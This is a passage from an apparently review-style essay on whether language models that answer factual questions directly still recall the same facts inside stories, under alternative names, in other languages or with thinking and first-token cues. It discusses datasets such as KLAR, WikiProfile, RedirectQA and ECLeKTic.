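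The wrong answers would mostly show whether the template or the model is at fault. If Gemma answers Washington, the template is probably at fault. If it answers Houston, or gives the wrong city for Kenya, it has failed to use a fact it gave when asked directly. Liu and colleagues checked the lost facts by hand but published only the counts. Until someone looks at the answers, 14% is best read as an upper limit on the share of known capitals that Gemma-3-12B really gets wrong in this scenario.

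### Several true answers, one accepted

A pair can also fail when both answers are true. Switzerland's national languages include German and French. If a model answers "German" directly and "French" in the scenario, the pair counts as a lost fact when the answer list includes only German, and as a gained fact when it includes only French.

KLAR's designers meant to avoid this, but the dataset still includes the official-language relation, which is probably why the nine models' direct scores in English are nearly equal (65% to 68%). Other relations have isolated cases of the same problem. KLAR lists France as the chess champion Boris Spassky's country of citizenship, but he grew up in the Soviet Union and became a French citizen in 1978. It places Turkey in Asia, although part of the country is in Europe.

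The weakness predates KLAR, which took its facts from BMLAMA. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) assembled BMLAMA from two earlier collections, including a multilingual version of LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test by Petroni and colleagues. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) criticize LAMA for counting true answers as errors. Their test replaces the open question with a fixed set of options, only one of which is correct.

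Wiland and colleagues also found that Antarctica was the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents. If even part of this imbalance carried over to KLAR, the three solved examples would often contain the answer to the next question, and a model could pass both halves of a pair by repeating that answer. This would be a less interesting explanation for the stable results on continents than the small number of possible answers.

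String matching also introduces errors. Liu and colleagues check only whether an output begins with the expected answer. Taken literally, this rule would accept "Nigeria" as the country whose capital is Niamey, because it begins with the correct answer, "Niger".

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the scoring method can affect a model's measured sensitivity to wording. The researchers gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded instructions. On a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the instructions when they took the option with the highest probability as its answer, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

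Hua and colleagues also had people check GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 questions from SimpleQA. For 88% of the questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 instructions. This suggests that changes in wording often affect the form of an answer more than its content. But the 88% includes questions that the model got wrong every time, so its answers could be less stable for facts it knows. The instructions also left the factual question unchanged, whereas a scenario changes it.

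### Controls that would separate the causes

To find out which change matters, researchers would need prompts that introduce the changes separately. The table shows how this could work for Germany. Every prompt has the same correct answer, and the results for each can be compared with those for the original direct question to identify lost and gained facts.

| Control | Example | What it adds to the direct question |
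|---|---|---|
| Reworded direct question | Which city serves as the capital of Germany? | New wording |
| Neutral sentence first | Alex is reading a newspaper. Where is Germany's capital located? | Extra text and a character |
| Scenario with the entity repeated | After arriving in Germany, Alex heads to the country's political capital. What is the capital of Germany? | The full story, without the need to refer back to it |

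The reworded question is the most urgent of these and takes almost no extra work, because KLAR already contains several versions. It would show how many facts a model misses when the wording changes but no scenario is added. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies cases in which a model answers the original question correctly but fails a paraphrase. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures both the share of right answers that a paraphrase turns wrong and the share of wrong answers that it turns right. If Gemma-3-12B lost 40 capitals to a simple rewording, there would be no reason to single out the scenario as the cause, but if it lost five, most of the 43 would need another explanation.

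The neutral sentence is a test of whether any added text has the same effect. The third control keeps the whole story but follows it with a question that a reader could answer without it. If accuracy recovers, the original failures depended on interpreting the question through the story. If it doesn't, the story disturbs recall even when the model doesn't need it to answer.

This last control would also remove the ambiguity about Texas, since its question names the entity. If the model then answers correctly, the reason could be the clearer question rather than the easier reference. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could restrict the test to current countries, or change the original scenario so that Alex "heads to the capital of Texas" and keep the question "Which city does Alex go to?"

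Under greedy decoding, a fact counts as lost whether the probability of the right answer fell from 51% to 49% or from 95% to 5%. Sampling many answers to each prompt would distinguish these cases. Repeating the test with different solved examples would also help.

Tests of more capable models need this control as well. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant context changed performance on individual questions, split the measurements into random halves, and checked whether the same questions changed in both. On SimpleQA, the correlation between the halves was 0.90 for Mistral Large 3 but only 0.40 for GPT-5.5. A low correlation can mean that a model's answers vary a lot between runs or that the context has little effect on them. In either case, the facts GPT-5.5 lost in one run would be a poor guide to those it would lose in the next.

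## Storing a fact and being able to recall it

Suppose a model names Nairobi as the capital of Kenya when asked directly but sends Alex to Mombasa in the story, and does both consistently enough to rule out chance. The obvious conclusion is that the model has stored the fact but failed to access it in the story. Liu and colleagues reason this way when they attribute such errors to contextual mediation "rather than missing factual knowledge". The conclusion depends on three premises:

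1. The correct direct answer shows that the model has stored the fact.
2. The scenario asks for the same fact.
3. The model had everything else it needed, such as an understanding of which country the story is about.

The scenario doesn't always clearly ask for the same fact, as the example of Texas and "the country's political capital" shows. A small model might also lose track of the story and never connect Alex's destination with Kenya. The error then wouldn't be evidence about whether the model can access the stored fact. Asking the model which country Alex has arrived in would be a simple way to check. The premise about storage seems safer than the other two, but it is hard to test because nobody can look up a fact about Kenya directly in a model's weights.

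### Right answers without the fact

Liu and colleagues take one correct greedy answer to one direct question as evidence that a model has stored a fact, but a model can answer correctly without having stored it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) distinguishes correct completions based on exact recall from those based on heuristics or guessing. One heuristic is prompt bias, where the wording favours a particular answer whatever the subject is. Another is person-name bias, where the model relies on the name alone. In Liu and colleagues' test, 294 of the 1,742 facts are about people's languages or citizenship. A model that has learned nothing about the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti could still guess from his name that his native language was Italian.

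Prompt bias was strong in the older gap-filling models. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) removed the subject from each test sentence and compared the model's predictions with those for the full sentence. The correlation between the two was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. The paper calls this "guided guessing", meaning that the prompt suggests a set of likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence on the choice.

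This kind of guessing can't explain much of the accuracy on capitals, because nearly every country has a different one and an answer that ignores the country will usually be wrong. It matters more for continents. If a model has stored a share $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest correctly with probability $g$, its accuracy is

$$a = k + (1-k)\,g$$

The nine models' average accuracy on direct questions about continents was 90.6%. Most countries are in Africa, Asia or Europe, so it seems plausible that one guess in three is right. In that case, $k$ is about 86% and roughly one correct answer in 20 is a guess.

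Guesses also create false failures. A model that guesses independently in the two formats will be right directly and wrong in the scenario with probability $g(1-g)$, and the reverse is equally likely. With the numbers above, it would lose six or seven of the 212 continent facts and gain as many, without having stored any of them. Comparing lost and gained facts therefore partly controls for guesses as well as for unstable answers. Gemma-3-12B lost 43 capitals and gained two, so guessing that is equally accurate in both formats could explain only about two of the losses.

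Sampling several answers to each question would also reveal random guesses, because they vary, but not a heuristic, which can give the same answer every time.

These problems complicate Petroni and colleagues' argument that their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows. Jiang, Xu and colleagues made the same argument in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), after an automatic search for better wordings raised accuracy on the gap-filling questions from 31.1% to 39.6%. But the argument holds only if the correct answers come from stored facts. Trying more prompts reveals more stored facts, but it also gives the model more chances to be right by luck.

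### One fact or many associations?

A deeper objection is that the model may not store Kenya's capital as a single fact. Training might instead leave many associations, each tied to a certain kind of text. One might link questions about Kenya's capital to "Nairobi", and another might link stories about travellers in Kenya to the same word. If the first were strong and the second weak or absent, a correct direct answer would show only that the model has the first, and its failure in the story would still be due to missing knowledge.

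An extreme version of this view is implausible, because the models usually answer correctly on stories with invented names that they have almost certainly never seen. Even Gemma-3-12B gave the right city in both formats for 268 of the 311 it knew directly, so what it has learned about capitals must apply well beyond the exact texts it was trained on.

A moderate version is much harder to rule out. In this version, associations carry over to new contexts, but less reliably the more those contexts differ from the training text. Someone who believes in a single stored fact would explain the same pattern by saying that the fact is harder to reach from unfamiliar contexts. The two descriptions lead to nearly the same predictions about a model's answers, so choosing between them would require evidence about how recall works inside the model. Unless it is a guess, the direct answer shows that the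 weights contain enough information to produce "Nairobi" in response to at least one prompt.

### Testing encoding and knowledge separately

Calderon and colleagues use a similarly modest definition of storage. They define both encoding and knowledge by what a model outputs, which also lets them test models whose weights and training data are secret. They build their test, WikiProfile, from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in training data.

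One of their examples uses the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether the model has encoded this fact, they give it the article's text up to the bassist's name and ask it to continue. They also give it nearly the same text followed by a question asking for the name. Both tasks recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data, without revealing the answer.

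The knowledge test leaves out the article and consists of four questions. Two direct questions ask for the band's bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in more conversational wording. Two reverse questions name the bassist and ask for the band, in the same two styles.

The grade $g(q)$ of a question $q$ is the share of correct answers among the model's eight attempts, not counting those that the grader can't mark as right or wrong. With $E_f$ for the two encoding tasks about a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the four questions, the definitions are

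$$\text{encoded:}\quad \exists\, q \in E_f \;\text{ with }\; g(q) > 0.5$$

$$\text{known:}\quad \forall\, q \in Q_f,\;\; g(q) > 0.5$$

A model therefore counts as encoding a fact if it usually succeeds on at least one of the two source-like tasks, and as knowing it only if it usually succeeds on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues require less for encoding because reproducing the fact in a single context is evidence of storage, while knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. They test encoding with thinking off, since a model could otherwise infer the answer from other facts. They test knowledge both with and without thinking.

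A scenario would fit into this scheme as a fifth question. A model that sends Alex to Mombasa would then count as encoding the capital of Kenya but not knowing it, even if it answers direct questions correctly. Whether the model "really" knows the capital therefore depends partly on how many contexts the definition of knowledge covers.

### What 13 models encode and recall

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions, and a multiple-choice version of each knowledge question. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions, and an automated check with web search removed those with several possible answers. The researchers then inspected 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and discarded 43 of them.

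They tested 13 models, with and without thinking, and sorted the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 35.3 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 32.8 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 23.6 |
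| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, encode 95–98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues say in their introduction that such models can't recall 25–33% of the facts without thinking. The table implies slightly more, 26% for Gemini-3-Pro and 34% for GPT-5. Most of these models' remaining errors therefore involve facts they can reproduce in a familiar setting.

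The definitions create part of this gap. If a model passed each of the six tasks independently 90% of the time, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the actual effect is probably smaller. On the two direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of the facts it encodes. It fails to recall about one in six, far fewer than in the headline result.

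The choice of threshold matters less. The strongest models still encode nearly all the facts even when a question needs a grade above 0.99, although recall failures become more common.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that scaling mainly improves encoding and doesn't necessarily improve recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of all facts that the model encodes but doesn't recall, even with thinking, rises from 13% at 1 billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion. But this share can rise because the larger model encodes more facts. Among encoded facts, the share that the model recalls directly rises from about 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Scaling therefore helps these models recall what they encode, though the largest still doesn't directly recall more than half of the facts it encodes.

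### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls only 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Researchers have usually attributed errors about rare facts to models not storing them. That explanation still fits small models, which also encode far fewer of the rare facts than of the popular ones.

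Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Models trained on "A is B" often fail when asked what B is, which is called the reversal curse. GPT-5 can recall 82.9% of the facts it encodes when the questions follow the order of the source, but only 74% when they reverse it. Liu and colleagues' models also did worse on direct questions about "capital of" than about "capital", but the two sets of facts differ, which may explain some of the gap.

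With multiple-choice questions, models no longer do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Nine of the 13 models do better on reverse questions, and the other four do about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and merely have trouble producing the answer.

A correct multiple-choice answer shows that the model has useful information about the fact, but not that it has an association leading from the bassist to the band. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band and check whether Bobby Paterson was its bassist, which uses only the direction it learned from the article. It can also eliminate wrong options such as Friends Again, which is named in the question as the founders' former group.

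Wording made much less difference. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 tests comparing questions close to the article's wording with more conversational ones, and found no significant difference in any of them after correcting for multiple comparisons. As with Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures, though, a model could score about the same on both styles while getting some facts right in only one.

### Why one context helps and another hurts

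WikiProfile's contextual question has a similar structure to Alex's story. In both, a passage introduces the subject, and then a question asks for a detail the passage leaves out. WikiProfile's article often helps a model recall the fact, while Alex's journey sometimes makes it fail, so extra text before a question does not by itself hurt recall.

Calderon and colleagues propose that recall stays tied to the conditions under which a model learned a fact. An article on Love and Money resembles the training text, while the story of a traveller with an invented name probably resembles little the model has read about Kenya. This would explain both results, but the article also provides more information. The passages average 116 words and describe the subject in detail, which can narrow down the answer even for a model that never saw them in training. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing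 answers that are hard to guess.

They didn't test scenarios, and they say their questions vary only in direction and wording. A direct test could ask for Kenya's capital after an encyclopedia paragraph, a travel guide passage and an unusual story, none of which contains the answer. If recall depends on how familiar the context is, accuracy should fall as the passages become less like the texts in which Nairobi usually appears.

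### How thinking recovers facts

In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that they encode but can't recall directly, compared with fewer than 20% of those they don't encode. It helps most where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, thinking raises recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it raises recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrows the gap from nine points to two.

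Models trained to think give the right answer in a larger share of their attempts when thinking is on, so more varied answers can't be the main reason that thinking helps. Variety would make a model more likely to be right at least once, but not more consistent. Thinking does have that effect on Gemma 3 models, which think only because the prompt tells them to. It makes them more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time. The profile table implies that thinking recovers only about 18% of the encoded facts that Gemma-3-12B can't recall directly.

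Thinking might also help by letting a model infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely, because the facts they test need only one step and thinking helps much less with facts that the model doesn't encode.

To look for the mechanism, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original text. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler template questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, which suggests that the model benefits from the extra computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then declined, and it never quite matched performance with real thinking.

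The content of the thinking helps too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off and gave the model the facts from its earlier thinking, without the statement that revealed the answer. It again named the tenth king correctly, while filler of the same length didn't help. They call this factual priming, where writing down related facts makes the right answer easier for the model to recall.

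The method can backfire because the model may invent some of those facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers, which would explain some of this difference. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

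Priming could also help with Alex's trip, since a few facts about Kenya would make an unfamiliar story more like an encyclopedia entry. Nobody appears to have tested this on mediated queries. If thinking let the model name a capital it had missed, this would support the view that the model had the fact all along, but it wouldn't show whether the model had first failed to recall the city or to follow the story.

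### Giving the model the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried a much smaller intervention, giving a model the first token of the correct answer and letting it continue. That token might be enough for a model that has stored the answer but began with the wrong token, just as "Charles" makes "Darwin" likely.

They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three English question sets. Their main results exclude single-token answers, since the cue would then be the whole answer. The cue corrected 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model, and at least 40% in all but the three least accurate models.

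The cue also made some correct answers wrong. For Llama-3.1 8B, it corrected 46.3% of the 4,628 errors but spoiled 5.5% of the correct answers. Overall, it corrected about five answers for each one it spoiled.

Other results suggest that many answers go wrong at the first token. Llama-3.1 8B is most uncertain there, and that uncertainty predicts whether the answer will be correct almost as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer. Supplying just the first token also corrected more of its errors than all the longer prefixes combined.

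However, the cue gives away part of the answer. Sok and colleagues point out that anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. In English, the first token averages three to four characters, and longer cues bring larger gains. The cue raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on a multilingual test by 22.1 points in English but only 7.5 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

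Some of the controls don't show whether the model is recalling a stored fact or guessing. Giving it a random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and a plausible but wrong token also lowered it. These results show that the model needs the right token, but a wrong hint would mislead both someone who had forgotten the answer and someone who was guessing.

Sok and colleagues' best control compares correct and incorrect starts more closely. They paired questions with the same broad type of answer, such as two questions about places, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, the first token of its partner's answer. Each token therefore served once as a correct start and once as an incorrect one. They used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely candidates. For the main comparison, the model's initial probabilities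 for the two starts also had to be within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. If the model were using the start only as a hint, it should continue both starts with similar confidence.

All four models in this experiment tended to be more confident after the correct start. This happened in 66.7% of cases for Llama-3.1 8B, 65.0% for Llama-3.1 70B, 64.2% for Qwen-2.5 7B and 60.0% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The difference is too consistent to be luck, so the models must have some information that favours the correct start.

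That information could still be less than the full fact. A model that has stored only that a painter was Italian may continue an Italian name more confidently than a Dutch one. Narrower answer types reduced the preference only slightly for Llama-3.1 8B, so this explanation is less likely but still possible. Because the model preferred the incorrect start in more than a third of cases, the experiment can't show which of the corrected errors were recall failures.

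Sok and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 8B with thinking, using 16 attempts per question. The model got at least one attempt right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. They treat one correct attempt as a sign that the model encodes the fact. This is a much looser standard than reproducing the fact in its original context, because a model with 16 attempts can also guess or infer the answer.

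Applying the cue to failed pairs would avoid part of the problem, since the direct answer is separate evidence that the model has the fact. If a model completed "Ouagadougou" from its first token in a story about Burkina Faso, the failure would seem to lie in starting the answer. The test wouldn't work for Berlin if the name is a single token.

### The comparison with human memory

Both research groups compare these failures with human forgetting. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, which the psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill studied in 1966, people can't produce a word they know, though they can often describe its meaning or give its first letter. Hearing the first sound often brings the word back. Sok and colleagues modelled their experiment on this effect, and Calderon and colleagues compare thinking to the deliberate effort people make to retrieve such words.

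Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson's 1973 principle of encoding specificity is more relevant to Alex's story. It holds that a cue helps to the extent that it matches what a person stored. For a language model, it would predict that the original article is a good cue and an unfamiliar scenario is a poor one. That prediction fits the WikiProfile results and most of the Alex story results, but it doesn't easily explain why scenarios improved recall of manufacturers in English.

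The comparison has limits, and neither group of researchers claims that models and people share a mechanism. Tulving and Thomson wrote about episodic memory, the memory of particular events, while a model has probably read about Nairobi in thousands of texts. A token can also be a whole word, which is a much bigger hint than a word's first sound.

The most important difference is that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state notice that something is missing, while the models in these experiments usually give a wrong answer. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 different first characters and choose among the results by its own confidence. This helped little, because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start than in the correct one.

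### Knowledge in the hidden states

Another way to look for stored facts is to examine a model's internal states. *Inside-Out* (2025), by some of the researchers behind the studies of recall and thinking, defines knowledge of a question by how well a model ranks possible answers. For a set $C$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones, it is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score $s$:

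$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[\,s(c) > s(w)\,]$$

Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's external knowledge with scores based on the probabilities it gives to the tokens of each answer, and its internal knowledge with scores based on its hidden states. If the internal measure is higher, the model has hidden knowledge that its outputs don't express. They report that, in some cases, a model encoded the right answer but never produced it in a very large number of attempts.

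Researchers usually read hidden states by training a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples which patterns go with correct answers. A probe's success is hard to interpret because the probe may pick up regularities in its training examples instead of reading the model's knowledge. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is true, but that a probe trained on one task works on another only when both require similar skills.

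The size of the effect also depends on the kind of question. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared the accuracy of probes with the accuracy of the answers two models chose. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the models. On most tests of academic and scientific knowledge, the difference was less than one point. These results are a reason to be cautious about claiming that models have hidden knowledge of plain facts, at least when the model can see the options.

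Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that appears hidden can be recalled with the right prompt. In a failed pair, the direct question is such a prompt, because the model answers it with Nairobi. A probe would be more useful on the scenario, where it could help show whether the hidden states favour Nairobi just before the model writes "Mombasa".

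## Other names, other languages and longer answers

A model that sends Alex to Mombasa may have trouble with stories, or it may recall Kenya's capital so unreliably that many other changes to the question would also make it fail. Testing changes that don't involve a story helps distinguish these explanations.

The simplest change is to reword the question. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues showed in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) that models can answer differently when a factual prompt is paraphrased. Later results disagree about how much wording matters. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between their two styles of question. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), accuracy on facts learned from declarative sentences was 99.7% when the request was also a declarative sentence and zero when it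 was a list. Rewriting the list request to end in "is" raised accuracy to 94.8%. Calderon and colleagues' facts come from Wikipedia, so the models' training data probably included many of them in several wordings, which may explain why style mattered less there.

Wording also affects whether a model relies on its memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models texts that contradicted what they had memorized. Just rephrasing the question could change a model's share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points.

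### The same entity under another name

Pelé's full name was Edson Arantes do Nascimento, and a model may know a fact about him under one name but not the other. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), using Wikipedia redirects, which forward readers from an alternative title to the main article. For example, "NYT" leads to "The New York Times".

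The RedirectQA dataset contains 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair have the same answer and differ only in the name used for the subject. The dataset covers 33 categories of redirects in three groups: alternative names and abbreviations, spelling variants, and common errors such as "Christian Ronaldo".

Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It gave the right birthplace for J. M. Coetzee with or without the full stops in his initials. Sometimes the alternative name worked better. The model gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly gave soccer when the question used his nickname, "Pepillo II".

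None of the 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, was fully consistent. Alternative names and abbreviations changed the outcome most often, and spelling variants least often. Initialisms such as NYT were especially hard, while long versions of a name caused fewer problems, possibly because they share words with the usual name. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. A second wording of the questions produced much the same pattern.

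Nishida and colleagues report a preliminary test of Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs. The model was right under the main name in 7,106 pairs. It was wrong under the other name in 2,821 of those, a conditional failure rate of about 40%. In another 608 pairs, it was right only under the other name. Gemma-3-12B's rate for capitals in the story was 14%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Pythia is a weaker model and the name test counts a fact once for each alternative name.

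A failure under another name can also come from missing knowledge. To give Jack Back's occupation, a model has to connect him with Guetta, which is a second fact. The researchers tried to test such connections by asking Pythia-12B whether two names belong to the same entity. It answered yes for only 33% of the true pairs, and its balanced accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. But Pythia is a base model and may be bad at yes/no questions. Its balanced accuracy was also similar for initialisms and long names, although recall was much less consistent for initialisms.

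Some of the alternative names are ambiguous too. Nearly 1,000 redirects are only a surname. The researchers removed names that exactly matched another entity's English label in Wikidata, but a surname alone can still suggest someone else. A model could then fail because the question has changed, as with the capital of "the country" when Alex is in Texas.

### Do different names lead to the same fact?

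If a model learned each name's facts separately, its accuracy with a name should depend on how often that name appeared in training, and mentions of the entity under other names shouldn't help. Nishida and colleagues checked this for models with public training data. They used a program that links names in text to Wikipedia entries to count how often each entity appeared in total and how often under the exact name in the question.

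The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly each count correlates with accuracy after accounting for the other. The table shows them for Pythia-12B.

| Questions | Total mentions of the entity | Mentions under the name in the question |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.142 | 0.074 |
| Main name | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Alternative name | 0.146 | 0.064 |

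The total number of times an entity is mentioned, under any of its names, still predicts accuracy when the frequency of the name in the question is held constant. This suggests that a model can use some of what it learned under the name Edson Arantes do Nascimento to answer a question about Pelé. For alternative names, the frequency of the name used also predicts accuracy. Nishida and colleagues conclude that recall is partly shared between names and partly tied to each one.

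That seems the most likely reading, but the evidence is fairly weak. A partial correlation of 0.142 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The linking program also makes mistakes, so the total may partly serve as a second estimate of how often the model saw the name in the question. The balance also differs between models. For alternative names, the largest OLMo 2 model's accuracy is less strongly related to total mentions (0.065) than to mentions of the name itself (0.114).

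### Facts recalled in one language and missed in another

Translating a question changes its wording, often the name of the entity, and usually the form of the answer. It's hard to test whether a fact carries over between languages, because a model may have read it separately in each. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, reduced this problem by looking for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One was the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

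They wrote 384 questions from such articles with Gemini's help, translated each into the other 11 languages, and had people check the results. Their transfer score is the share of facts a model gets right in another language, out of those it gets right in the article's language. The conditional failure rate is 100% minus this score.

GPT-4o had the highest transfer score, at 67.0%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Pro at 65.0%, so even the best models of early 2025 failed to transfer about a third of the facts they had just recalled. Gemma 2 9B failed to transfer about 60%. Models transferred facts much better between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 100% from German to Indonesian (on only 16 questions) but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

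Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it could use knowledge from other languages raised its transfer score only from 62.3% to 64.4%. Naming the language of the article raised it to 70.0%, and adding the article's original title raised it to 75.8%. When the prompt included the relevant passage in its original language, the score was 96.0%. The model could therefore understand the question and translate the answer, so most of its failures came from recall.

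### Lost facts or less certain answers?

The transfer score counts lost facts but not gained ones, and each answer is a single attempt, so some losses could come from unstable answers. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, examined this with five newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the *ECLeKTic* questions, these two gave the right answer in both languages about 51% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

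The researchers consider two explanations for why a model might answer a question less reliably in Hebrew than in Hindi. If the model can't reach the fact in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers should centre on something unrelated to its Hindi answer. If it is merely less certain in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers should scatter around the Hindi one. One question was when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi. Its answers in other languages varied widely, but their average was close to the right year, as the second explanation would predict.

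Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers per question in each language, converted them into vectors and compared the averages. For about 90% of the questions, the difference between languages was no larger than they would expect between correct answers in different languages. They conclude that most of the gap comes from greater variation. The conclusion is plausible, but the method is rather coarse, since two sets of answers can have similar average vectors but different most common answers. For example, a model's guesses can average 1992 even if few of them are "1992".

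Liu and colleagues record only one greedy answer to each mediated query, which may not be typical of the model's answers over many attempts. On the Kreeda Bharti question, Gemini 2.5 Flash's sampled answers averaged 1991.7, but it always answered 1986 at temperature zero, the setting closest to greedy decoding.

### How much of the language gap is about names?

Piratla and colleagues report that keeping the entity's name in its original language while translating the rest of the question closed 60–70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models. The name seems to be the hardest part of the question to transfer between languages.

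*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on all the facts and languages in KLAR, the dataset behind the mediated queries, and found a similar effect. Of the facts that Gemma-3-12B got right in at least one of two languages, it got 78% right in both. Adding the English name in brackets after the local one raised this share to 83%. For the smallest Llama model, the share rose from 54% to 63%. The larger OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English, gained the most.

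A model can get a fact wrong because it misreads a name. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English. When asked in Hindi, it misread the name as part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

Aggarwal and colleagues asked 14 models which country various cities, people and festivals belong to, in 13 languages. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.36% of the time when the question was in the language of the country concerned, and 9.85% of the time when it was in another language. They take this as evidence that models store facts separately by language. However, a model could do well on the first set of questions by answering "Greece" to every question in Greek. The figures are also averages over groups of questions, so they don't show how many individual facts a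 model recalled in one language and missed in another.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled answers from four newer open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, and again found unstable answers across languages.

### Five questions in one

A longer request can keep the usual name and language but ask for several facts together. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares this with asking for each fact separately. Its test, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half among the most viewed in their categories and half among the least viewed. Each topic has five short questions and one long question that lists all five. For the Punic Wars, the short questions include when the first war took place and which two powers fought.

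The researchers tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. Let $S_k$ be 1 if the model gets fact $k$ right when asked separately and 0 if it doesn't, and let $L_k$ be the same for the long answer. For $N$ facts, the alignment score is

$$\text{Align} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,S_k = L_k\,]$$

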